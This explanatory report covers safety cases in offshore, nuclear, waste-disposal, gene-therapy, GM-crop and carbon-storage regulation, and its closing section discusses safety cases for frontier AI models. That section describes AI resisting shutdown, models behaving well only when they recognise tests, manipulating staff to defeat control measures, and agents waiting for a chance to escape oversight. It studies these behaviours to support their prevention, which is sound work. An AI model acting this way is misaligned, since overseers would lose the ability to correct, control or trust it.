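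One accident cannot show how common such failures are, and investigators study the safety cases that preceded disasters far more closely than those of aircraft that landed safely. But the complaint about paperwork has persisted. According to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*, offshore safety cases run to 400 to 800 pages, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the regulator replaced two of its guides with a simpler one intended to make safety cases "practical, operational documents" again.

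### Does arguing for safety make people overlook danger?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that requiring engineers to argue that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes and explain away the rest. She thought engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe, and design those possibilities out. She also complained that there was little evidence that safety cases worked.

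Suppose a platform's gas detector has passed 200 tests and given three unexplained false alarms. An engineer arguing that the detector is reliable would cite the 200 passes. An engineer looking for ways people could die might ask whether the crew will get tired of false alarms and switch the detector off. That question is more useful, but the first engineer's task doesn't prompt it.

Defenders of safety cases have three main replies. The first is that someone independent, such as the regulator or the verifier, should challenge the argument. This is reasonable, but the Nimrod project had an independent adviser too. A reviewer mostly sees the evidence the author chose to include, and may not have time to look for what is missing from an 800-page document. Independent review probably works better if the reviewer can run tests, question staff and refuse permission.

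Another reply is to put the counter-evidence into the safety case. In the early 2010s, John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed that the writers of a safety case list the reasons for doubting each claim, then try to eliminate them one by one. For the gas detector, one doubt would be "the crew may switch it off". The writers could answer it with records showing that this had never happened, or by redesigning the detector so that it can't be switched off. The regulator would see any doubt that remained. The 2021 standard for drawing safety arguments, described earlier, also lets writers show challenges in the diagram.

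Psychology experiments give this idea some support. In 1984, Charles Lord and colleagues reported that people judged evidence less one-sidedly when they had to consider how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. Telling them to be fair did much less. The participants were students judging questions such as whether the death penalty deters murder, so engineers with a deadline might not benefit as much.

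The last reply is to build the safety case during design. An engineer who finds a fire hazard in the first month can move a fuel pipe on a drawing, but once the platform is finished and customers are waiting, the same engineer has a strong reason to argue that the pipe is fine where it is. Starting early would not have saved the Nimrod, whose design dated from the 1960s. Old equipment needs people willing to reconsider long-accepted decisions.

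Leveson's objection therefore seems strongest against a safety case that a company writes after the design is finished, to obtain permission. It is weaker where engineers use the case to find hazards while they can still change the design. Both kinds of safety case can satisfy a regulation that only specifies the finished document's contents, which is a good reason for the offshore rules to involve the regulator and the verifier before the design is complete.

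### Which features have evidence behind them?

The best-supported feature of these laws is a duty to keep checking the equipment's actual condition against the safety case. HSE inspectors found that equipment could deteriorate after the safety case was accepted, and the cracks at Hunterston B show that a measurable limit can stop a plant from operating outside its safety case.

The evidence for using independent reviewers and having operators write their own safety cases comes mainly from accident inquiries. The Nimrod Review explains in detail how a safety case failed without these practices, but it cannot show how many accidents they prevent elsewhere. Similar evidence supports giving the regulator power to refuse permission to operate, and a company also has less reason to fix a poor safety case if it can start operating anyway. Some laboratory evidence supports listing counter-evidence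 in the safety case, and the support for starting the case during design comes mostly from engineering experience.

Review intervals and disproportion factors are mostly matters of judgement. Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewing a platform every five years is safer than every seven, or whether ten is the right disproportion factor for a chemical plant. Nuclear reviews are half as frequent as offshore ones, although annual checks and planned shutdowns fill some of the gap. A fixed interval is easy to enforce and stops a busy company from putting off a review. But when the graphite at Hunterston B was cracking quickly, ONR allowed only about six months before the operator had to justify running the reactor again.

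## Which laws demand proof of safety decades or millennia ahead?

Before burying spent nuclear fuel, a company or government agency generally has to argue that people will be safe from it for thousands of years, or for a million years at one American site. These arguments are full long-term safety cases, and they have to account for changes such as corrosion and a different climate. Laws on gene therapy, genetically modified crops and underground storage of carbon dioxide also deal with slow harm, but they rely more on checking what happens after approval.

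### How safe must Yucca Mountain be, and for how long?

Spent nuclear fuel contains substances that decay at very different speeds. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so only about a thousandth of it remains after 300 years. Neptunium-237 has a half-life of over two million years, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), a judgment on the American rules. Roughly 70% of it would remain after a million years.

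In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, the only site that the Department of Energy could study for a national nuclear waste repository. The department planned to put up to 70,000 tonnes of waste in metal containers in tunnels about 300 metres underground. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the radiation limits. The department, as the duty holder, must show that it will meet them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether it has done so.

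The limits, in eCFR's *Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal*, apply from the day the department seals the tunnels:

| Time after sealing | Most radiation that a person nearby may receive from the waste |
|---|---|
| First 10,000 years | 0.15 millisieverts a year |
| From 10,000 to 1 million years | 1 millisievert a year |

A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose, weighted by the harm it is likely to do. Americans receive about 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources. Separate limits protect groundwater, but only for the first 10,000 years.

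### What does the law accept in place of proof?

Nobody can test a container for 10,000 years, so the department has to show a "reasonable expectation" that it will meet the limits, which under EPA's rule "requires less than absolute proof". The department can't leave out an important factor just because it is hard to measure. For uncertain quantities, such as how fast the containers corrode, it has to consider the whole reasonable range, not just the extremes. It runs its model many times with different combinations of these values, and the NRC compares the average dose with the limit.

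Using the average rather than the median can change whether a repository passes. Suppose the department simulates 100 possible futures for the year 300,000. In 90 of them the dose is 0.2 millisieverts, and in the other ten the containers fail early and the dose is 10. The average is 1.18 millisieverts, so the repository fails. The median, or middle result, is 0.2. EPA had earlier proposed to use the median for the period after 10,000 years, with a limit of 3.5 millisieverts, and this repository would have passed.

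The department may ignore events with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of happening in any year. Over 10,000 years, an event just below that cut-off has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, which seems small enough to leave out. Over a million years, the chance is nearly 1 in 100. The rule adds some requirements on earthquakes, volcanoes, climate and corrosion for the period after 10,000 years, but keeps the same yearly cut-off. Keeping the cut-off seems generous to the department, particularly if there are several such events.

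### The farmer and the drillers

The dose limits are set for a hypothetical person called the "reasonably maximally exposed individual". This person lives above the most contaminated groundwater outside the repository's boundary, which is about 18 kilometres to the south. The person drinks two litres of well water a day, and eats and lives like the present residents of Amargosa Valley, the nearest farming town.

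The department must assume that society, technology and human biology stay as they are on the day it applies for a licence. In its model, people in the year 400,000 eat what residents of a small Nevada town ate in the early twenty-first century. But the department must vary the geology, water flow and climate.

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the federal government, had found that nobody could predict human activity beyond a few centuries at most, so the assumption is not a forecast. Fixing it prevents an endless argument in which the department could suppose that future doctors will cure cancer and Nevada could suppose that future people will live in the tunnels.

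EPA's rule also covers accidental drilling. The department must work out the earliest date when a container would be so decayed that a drilling crew could go through it without noticing. It must then assume that one crew, looking for water with today's methods, drills through one container into the groundwater below and fails to seal the hole properly. The hypothetical farmer's resulting dose must stay within the same two limits.

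One borehole in a million years is not realistic either. The scenario tests whether a single mistake would be disastrous, and the department does not have to estimate how likely that mistake is. A repository could pass this test and still perform badly if people drilled there every century.

### Why did a court reject the 10,000-year limit?

EPA's first version of the rule, from 2001, set no dose limit after 10,000 years. The department had to calculate and publish the later doses, but even very high doses would not have been grounds for denying it the licence. Issues in Science and Technology's *Nuclear Waste and the Distant Future* explains that EPA took the 10,000-year period from its rules for another repository, in New Mexico, and that no hazardous waste rule covered a longer period.

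In 1992 Congress gave EPA less freedom than usual by requiring its Yucca Mountain standards to be "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. In 1995 the academy reported that the greatest danger might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial, once the containers had failed. It found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years, and thought scientists could assess most of the site's physical behaviour for about a million. It recommended applying the limit at the time of greatest risk.

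EPA replied that a model can produce numbers for the year 500,000, but that they may not be reliable enough for a licensing decision. It also said that many other countries used a 10,000-year period, and that a shorter period would make designers focus on what they could control.

Nevada and several environmental groups sued. They first had to show that someone had suffered an injury, although the radiation might not reach anyone for thousands of years. One group relied on Ed Goedhart, a member who lived 18 miles from the site. The court accepted that his injury was "actual or imminent" because the government planned to bury the waste near his home.

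In July 2004 the court struck down the 10,000-year limit because EPA had rejected the academy's main recommendation when the statute required a rule consistent with it. As EPA has since pointed out, the court did not find that 10,000 years was too short to be safe. The judges said the case might have been very different if EPA had started from the time of greatest risk and then adjusted the standard for policy reasons. They also said Congress could change the law if it preferred a shorter period. The court left the "reasonable expectation" standard in place, though Nevada had challenged the NRC's use of it.

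The case therefore does not establish that a safety standard must last as long as the danger. Without the 1992 statute's unusual wording, EPA might well have kept its 10,000-year compliance period.

The rule that replaced it (Federal Register, 2008) raises the limit almost sevenfold in year 10,001, to 1 millisievert a year, and keeps it there up to a million years, so people in the distant future get less protection. EPA's best defence is that many countries use 1 millisievert as the general yearly limit for the public and that the forecasts become less certain, though uncertainty about a dose does not make it less harmful to the person who receives it.

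The department applied for a licence in 2008. The NRC's staff later concluded that the design would meet the long-term limits, but the commission has never made a final decision. The licensing proceeding is suspended and nobody has permission to build, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse*. In 2026 the department signed preliminary agreements with five other states that might host nuclear facilities, including ones for final disposal, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*.

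### The New Mexico repository

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) has accepted waste from the American nuclear-weapons programme since 1999. Its tunnels lie about 650 metres down in a bed of salt, which slowly closes around the waste. The EPA decides whether the site meets the standard.

WIPP's main rule limits the total amount of radioactive material that escapes over 10,000 years. The chance of exceeding the limit must be below 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times the limit must be below 1 in 1,000.

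There is oil and gas in the area, so drilling is a bigger worry than in the Nevada desert. The department has to assume that people will drill for the next 10,000 years at the region's average rate over the past 100 years. Between the first application in 1996 and the one in 2019, this rate roughly doubled, to about one deep borehole per square kilometre every century.

The rules are strict about safety after the operator has given up control. The department can assume that guards, fences and maintenance will keep intruders out for at most 100 years after closure. From year 101, its calculation must assume that nobody is looking after the site, even if the government intends to stay. The department also hoped to get credit for warning monuments, which it thought would deter nearly all drilling for several centuries, but EPA refused in 1998.

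The department must show EPA every five years, until the site's decommissioning ends, that WIPP still complies. EPA had recertified the site four times by 2022. EPA therefore regularly checks whether the 10,000-year argument still holds given new facts, such as the rising drilling rate.

WIPP's most serious accident happened in February 2014, when a drum burst underground. Workers elsewhere had packed it with the wrong absorbent, an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. A small amount of radioactive material reached the surface, and the site stopped taking waste for nearly three years. Repositories need an ordinary operational safety case as well as a long-term one, because a good argument about the next 10,000 years of geology does not protect against packing mistakes.

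### Finland's licence

On 22 October 2026, Finland's government granted the world's first operating licence for a spent nuclear fuel repository, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). Posiva, which runs the repository, will seal the fuel in canisters at a plant on the island of Olkiluoto. The licence also covers this plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026).

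Each canister has an iron core and a copper shell. Posiva will place the canisters 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock and surround them with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet. STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, says in its statement *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026) that safety does not depend on any one of these barriers.

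Finland's nuclear waste rules cap the yearly dose for the most exposed people at 0.1 millisieverts for at least several thousand years. After that, the limits apply to the amount of each radioactive substance that escapes into the environment, so the applicant only has to predict what the rock and the canisters will do, not how people will live.

The government could grant the licence only if STUK supported it. Posiva applied at the end of 2021, and the ministry originally asked for STUK's opinion by the end of 2023, but STUK did not give its approval until August 2026. The delay was partly because Posiva had replaced the clay in its original plans with a different one. STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*, from December 2025, explains that Posiva still had to show how the new clay would perform in the long term, which here means at least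 tens of thousands of years. By the time of the approval, the regulator and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

Posiva can't bury any fuel until STUK has inspected the site and agreed to the start. In August the company hoped to be ready by the end of 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026). By October it said it had no exact timetable, as dpa-AFX's *Finnische Regierung gibt grünes Licht für Atommüll-Endlager* (2026) reported.

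Posiva's licence lasts until the end of 2070, but burying all the fuel should take about 100 years, according to Interfax's *Posiva Oy первой в мире получила лицензию на эксплуатацию установки по захоронению*, so Posiva will need further permission for roughly the second half of the work. STUK also proposed that within ten years Posiva carry out a periodic safety review, as reactor operators do, and update its long-term safety case to match the system it has built.

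### How much radiation does Sweden's risk limit allow?

Sweden plans to use the same kind of copper canister at Forsmark, north of Stockholm. The government approved the repository in 2022, and a court granted the environmental permit in 2024. Swedish rules limit risk instead of dose. For a typical member of the most exposed group, the yearly risk of cancer or hereditary harm from the repository may not exceed one in a million.

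To turn this into a dose, the Swedish regulator uses a factor of 7.3% per sievert, meaning that a dose of one sievert (1,000 millisieverts) brings a 7.3% chance of harm. The dose limit is the permitted risk divided by this factor:

0.000001 ÷ 0.073 = 0.0000137 sieverts, or about 0.014 millisieverts a year.

That is about as much as one chest X-ray, about a tenth of Yucca Mountain's limit for the first 10,000 years, and about a seventieth of its limit for later years. The later limit, 1 millisievert a year, corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000, not far below HSE's usual limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public in Britain.

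The Swedish limit is a little less strict than it looks. It accounts for probability, so a scenario with only a 1 in 10 chance of happening may involve a dose ten times as high. And if only a few people would be exposed, the regulator can accept a risk of 1 in 100,000, which allows about 0.14 millisieverts, close to the American limit for the first 10,000 years.

### Gene therapy: 15 years of follow-up

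Some gene therapies insert DNA into a patient's cells. If the DNA lands near a gene that controls growth, the cell may turn cancerous years later. Around 2000, doctors in France and Britain used such a therapy on 20 boys with a severe immune disorder, and five later developed leukaemia.

The FDA now advises companies to follow patients for up to 15 years after treatment with products that insert or edit DNA. It recommends a medical examination every year for the first five years and contact with the patient at least once a year for the next ten. For treatments that use some viruses that rarely insert their DNA into the patient's, it suggests up to five years of follow-up. The advice is not binding, but the FDA can make a long-term study a condition of approval.

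The company does not have to wait for the results. It needs trial evidence that the benefits outweigh the known risks, but it does not have to show that patients will be well in year 15. This makes sense for a dying child, because the results of a 15-year trial would come too late.

In 2022 the FDA approved Skysona, a gene therapy for a fatal brain disease in boys. Two years later, researchers reported that seven of the 67 boys in its trials had developed blood cancers, between about one and eight years after treatment. In 2025 the FDA restricted its use to boys without a suitable bone-marrow donor. Follow-up protected later patients, but doctors could not remove the inserted DNA from the boys they had already treated.

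Small studies can also miss rare harms. If a therapy gave cancer to 1 patient in 200, a study of 67 patients would have about a 70% chance of including no cases, however long it lasted.

### Modified crops: permission for ten years at a time

Under the EU's main directive on genetically modified organisms, a company must assess a modified crop's delayed effects before it can get approval to sell the seeds. These include effects that appear only after the company has stopped selling the crop. The directive does not say how far into the future the assessment must extend.

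Insect-resistant maize, for example, produces a protein that kills caterpillars, but a few may survive and pass on their resistance. The company can predict that this will happen eventually, but predicting whether it will take five years or 30 is much harder, because the timing depends on how much maize farmers plant and whether they leave ordinary maize nearby for non-resistant insects.

The directive deals with this uncertainty through monitoring and an expiry date. The company must follow a monitoring plan and report the results. Consent lasts at most ten years, and to renew it the company must submit what it has learned. An authority can also act sooner if new evidence shows a danger. But the directive does not require the company to set money aside for later damage, and withdrawing consent does not remove pollen or seeds that have already spread.

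Expiry dates are only useful if authorities keep to them. In 2007, the maker of MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, applied to renew its EU permission to grow the crop. More than a decade later, the authorities had not decided, and farmers in Spain and Portugal were still growing it lawfully.

### Carbon dioxide: handing the site to the state

Companies can store carbon dioxide by pumping it into porous rock, under a layer that gas can't easily pass through. The EU's 2009 directive on storage requires a permit, which the national authority can grant only if it is satisfied that there is no significant risk of leakage. The applicant builds a computer model of the rock and predicts how the gas will move, including along old wells, which are among the most likely places for it to leak.

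Suppose a Danish company pumps carbon dioxide under the North Sea from 2030 to 2050, then closes the site. It stays responsible for monitoring and repairs. It can normally hand the site over to the state after at least 20 years, so in 2070, though the authority can agree to an earlier date. For the transfer, all the available evidence must indicate that the gas will stay underground permanently. The company has to show that:

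- the gas has behaved as the model predicted;
- there is no detectable leak;
- the site is becoming more stable.

It makes sense for the authority to judge the claim of permanence after 40 years of measurements, because it can then compare the company's predictions with what happened. If a company predicted in 2030 that the gas would spread two kilometres by 2060, and it spread five, the company would have trouble convincing the authority that its predictions for 2500 were reliable.

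The company must provide financial security before it starts pumping. Before the transfer, it must also pay the state at least the expected cost of monitoring the site for another 30 years, in this case to 2100. After that, taxpayers carry most of the remaining risk. The state can reclaim its costs from a company that was at fault, for instance because it hid data, but only if the company still exists.

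| | Prediction before approval | Observation afterwards | Money set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent nuclear fuel | Yes, for thousands of years or up to a million | Yes, mostly until closure | Yes |
| Gene therapy (US) | Only a limited one, based on trials | Yes, for up to 15 years | No special fund |
| Modified crops (EU) | Yes, but for no stated period | Yes, with renewal at least every ten years | No |
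| Stored carbon dioxide (EU) | Yes, and again before transfer to the state | Yes, by the company and then the state | Yes |

### Which methods depend on predictable physics?

These laws use six main methods for dealing with the distant future:

| Method | Example | Does it depend on well-understood physics? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | One million years at Yucca Mountain | Yes, if the applicant has to predict the whole period |
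| Stylised scenarios | One crew drilling through one container | Yes, for everything the scenario does not fix |
| Passive barriers | Copper, clay, salt and rock | Yes, heavily |
| Staged permission | Finland's separate decisions on building, operating and starting | Not much |
| Reversibility | Keeping waste retrievable for a time | Not much, but someone has to notice the problem |
| Financial security | Payment for 30 years of monitoring | Not much, but someone has to estimate the cost |

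The horizon at Yucca Mountain is a million years because scientists thought they could set reasonable bounds on the site's geological behaviour for about that long. The 15-year period for gene therapy is based on experience of how late cancers can appear, and the FDA could extend it if cancers began to appear in year 16.

Passive barriers work without anyone's help, so they suit periods when nobody may be around. But the applicant has to know how they fail. Posiva's canisters have a copper shell five centimetres thick, according to dpa-AFX. If corrosion removed a ten-thousandth of a millimetre a year, the shell would last 500,000 years, but at ten times that rate it would last only 50,000. Engineers can measure such rates in a laboratory, but the calculation holds only if the same chemistry continues underground for the whole period.

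Even here, the science can be disputed. In 2018 a Swedish environmental court advised the government not to approve the Forsmark repository without more evidence on how copper would corrode, a question that experiments could help answer. The country's nuclear regulator thought the evidence was good enough, and the government eventually agreed.

Stylised scenarios are also suitable only when people's behaviour does not affect the hazard. Holding society constant is acceptable for buried waste because the waste will decay at the same rate whatever people do. It would be a poor assumption for insect-resistant maize, since farmers' planting decisions affect how quickly caterpillars evolve resistance. A model that assumes fixed farming habits could miss the main way the crop stops working.

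Staged permission and reversibility are more useful when prediction is difficult, because a regulator can stop a project if early results are bad. But stopping becomes harder as the project goes on. Posiva had been building at its site for 22 years by the time it got its operating licence, and a refusal would have wasted much of that work.

Reversibility can also conflict with passive safety. France requires its planned nuclear waste repository to be reversible for at least 100 years, so that later generations can change the plan or remove the waste. But until the tunnels are sealed, they need pumps, ventilation and guards, and the waste is not fully isolated. A company storing carbon dioxide underground can stop pumping and release some pressure, but it would struggle to recover all the gas.

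Financial security helps when the company no longer exists or has lost interest. Finnish nuclear companies have paid into a state waste fund since 1988, according to the country's economy ministry (TEM, 2026), and Finland now has a nearly finished repository. Congress set up the American fund in 1982, and it holds more than $40 billion from nuclear power companies and their customers. In 2013 a federal court ordered the government to stop charging the fee that supplied the fund, because the government no longer had a credible waste plan on which to base the amount.

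## Could anyone make a long-term safety case for a frontier model?

With present methods, probably nobody could make a convincing case that a frontier model will stay safe for decades. Testing alone cannot show that a disaster is rare enough, and the model, its tools and its users all change quickly. A developer might make a reasonable case for a few months if it keeps the model on its own computers and can switch it off.

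### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds, and much of the later work on AI safety cases uses its scheme. The paper compares the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Why the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. | The robber is an infant. |
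| Control | The system could not cause one under the restrictions in place. | The robber is in jail. |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended. | The robber does not steal. |
| Deference | AI advisers with good judgement say the system is safe. | The head of the security firm says so. |

Suppose a developer has to argue that its new model will not help anyone black out a city. For an inability argument, a "red team" of experts plays the attackers and lists ways someone might use the model to cause a blackout. The team then designs harmless tasks that need similar skills. The developer trains the model on examples of people doing these tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, then tests it on them. If the model still fails, the developer can argue that it could not help with a real attack either.

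The argument also depends on claims that are harder to check. The extra training must be good enough to reveal the ability if it exists, and the red team must be about as inventive as real attackers. The model must also stay incapable throughout the "deployment window", the period that the safety case covers. Because of these doubts, Clymer and colleagues want a margin of safety, such as evidence that the model fails even much easier versions of the tasks.

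A control argument also uses a red team, but here the team tries to get past the developer's safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on what the model can reach. The developer assumes that some users, and perhaps the model itself, are doing their best to cause harm. For a trustworthiness argument, the developer has to show that the model behaves well where people can check its behaviour and will continue to where they can't. Deference is meant for systems too complex for people to assess. It relies on the AI advisers, which need their own trustworthiness argument.

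Clymer and colleagues rated 16 specific arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how strong they could be and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None got top marks on all three.

### Why is "it can't do it" no longer enough?

In 2024, the natural starting point for a safety case was an inability argument, which holds that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) described even the strongest models as "not yet capable enough" to pose catastrophic risks in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Buhl and colleagues thought developers could already make reasonable inability arguments, but expected these arguments to stop working as models improved.

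For cyberattacks, that has happened to at least one model. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in September that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a Critical capability as one that could create "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", and the *Preparedness Framework* itself defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that has put a model at this level can't argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm online. It might still make an inability argument about a smaller model or a different danger.

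Control arguments may weaken next. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) discusses the risk that a model manipulates its developer's staff. A control argument depends on the assumption that the red team is at least as good at manipulation as the model. That assumption becomes hard to defend once the model is about as skilled as human experts, and the developer would then have to rely on arguments that the model is trustworthy.

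But developers are not ready to rely on trustworthiness. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" (alignment is the training that makes a model act as its developer intends). During research, it depends heavily on isolating its models and cutting them off from the internet. A safety case written today for the most capable models would therefore rest mainly on control, while the models are getting better at escaping it.

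### What do developers publish?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which explain what its models can do, how they might cause harm and how its safeguards reduce the danger. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not negligible. It argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it was not capable enough to carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed. The argument combines trustworthiness with inability, so its conclusion does not depend entirely on either.

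Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capability levels. It also calls for this review for some large internal uses.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

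OpenAI's proposal would give several senior managers a veto over each training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. These measures would make a safety case harder to ignore, though everyone with a veto would still work for the company. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

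By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post, describes. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to check four claims:

- training did not give the models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not provoke subversion;
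- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
- people could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

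Three of Apollo's four claims concern what the models have done so far. The fourth, about detection, extends slightly into the future, but it could stop being true if a later model reasoned in a way people could not read. None of the four is about how the models will behave in five years.

Company frameworks have a similar gap. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them, most got close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Measures against loss of control were also underdeveloped, and companies often described research they hoped to do rather than measures they had. A safety case for the next 20 years would have to address dangers nobody has identified yet, while one for next month could perhaps concentrate on known dangers.

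### How many tests would be enough?

The case for the hospital robot used a shortcut: after a run of tests without a failure, divide three by the number of tests. It comes from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

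(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

At one answer a minute, a person working full-time would take about 25 years, or 50,000 hours, to judge three million answers. If a single answer failed, supporting the same claim would take about 4.7 million trials instead of three million.

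A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high for a popular model. At 100 million requests a day, it would mean 100 failures a day. If each failure could be disastrous, the developer might want to show that the model would average less than one failure every ten years, which would take more than a trillion trials without a failure.

Waiting for evidence from real use is even less practical. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a target that keeps the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. By the same rule, a developer would need about 30 million years without such an event to show from experience alone that it met this target.

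Engineers in other industries deal with this by testing parts separately and combining the results. Clymer and colleagues describe a similar approach for AI, in which one model does the work and two others monitor it. If each model fails once in 1,000 tasks, and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail together once in a billion tasks. The developer could support that figure with about 9,000 trials, 3,000 for each model, instead of three billion.

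The calculation no longer holds if the failures are related. Suppose that one in every hundred of the first model's failures has a cause that also makes both watchers fail. All three then fail together once in 100,000 tasks, which is 10,000 times as often as if their failures were unrelated. There could be many such causes. For example, the models might have learned the same mistake from similar data, or one trick by a user might work on all of them.

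Small risks also add up over time. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If 20 developers each ran a system with that yearly risk, and the risks were independent, the chance would be about 86%. The yearly risk would not stay constant for so long, but the calculation shows why a limit that sounds strict for one system in one year may be too loose for a whole industry.

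### When do clean tests mislead?

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Both assumptions are doubtful for a general-purpose model.

A developer might produce its three million tests by writing 3,000 questions and having software reword each one a thousand times. If the model handles one version of a question safely, it will probably do the same with most of the others. The evidence may then be closer to 3,000 independent trials, enough for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

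The conditions also change after release. Users can spend years looking for ways round a model's safeguards, when a test team may have had only a few weeks. Clymer and colleagues also warn of "drifters", systems whose behaviour shifts gradually over a long run, which a short test would miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. This is a good example of learning from use, but it is also a reason to distrust the earlier clean test results.

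A model that can tell when it is being tested causes a deeper problem. If it behaves badly only when it finds no sign of a test, and it recognises 99% of tests, only 30,000 of three million clean trials would be informative. The developer could then claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million, and even that assumes the unrecognised tests resemble real use. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would show how it behaves at other times.

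OpenAI's September proposal recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and stop a run if the rate reaches a set level. This should help if developers can measure recognition reliably. Clymer and colleagues also suggest testing auditors by training models with known faults and having the auditors predict how those models will behave. If the auditors miss the faults, their approval of a real model should carry little weight.

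### Should some AI agents never be built?

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues argued that for one kind of AI, safety testing cannot work. Their subject is the "long-term planning agent", a system that chooses between plans by how well it expects them to serve a goal over a long period. An example would be an agent trained to collect as much reward as possible over many years. The argument goes roughly like this:

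1. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have a reason to secure its future reward. People might switch it off or change how they reward it, so it would have a reason to stop them.
2. Suppose testers give it a real chance to escape their control. It might take the chance, so the test is dangerous.
3. Suppose they give it no such chance. A capable agent could work out that misbehaving would fail, and behave well until it had a better opportunity. Passing the test would then be uninformative.
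4. Since neither kind of test can establish safety, governments should forbid developers to build such agents, and control the resources needed to build them.

The argument applies to any agent that plans well for a goal that human interference could threaten, even if the agent is not hostile to people. It does not cover every chatbot.

One reply is that developers could examine an agent's internal workings instead of its behaviour. If they could find out what it "believed" about the effects of its actions, they would rely less on its good behaviour in tests. But Clymer and colleagues reported in 2024 that nobody had definitively located a model's beliefs this way, and thought that a safety argument based on this method might need substantial research progress. Cohen and colleagues could accept the reply and still say that nobody should build the agents until the method works.

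Another reply is that a developer can test an agent by giving it slightly more freedom at each stage and having other systems check its work, so that a single failure does limited damage. This should catch faults that appear at random, because they would become more frequent before they became disastrous. It works less well against an agent that waits for more freedom before misbehaving. Clymer and colleagues accept that several AI systems might seem safe and then act together without warning.

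The best reply is probably that step 3 overestimates the agent. An agent that is unsure whether an opportunity is real takes a risk by using it. If developers create 1,000 realistic fake opportunities for every real one, an agent that wants to escape will probably either reveal itself or keep waiting, and it can do little harm while it waits. The difficulty is making the fakes realistic enough. An agent would have few ways to check whether an email account is fake, but a fake national power grid would be much harder to build, and the largest opportunities matter most.

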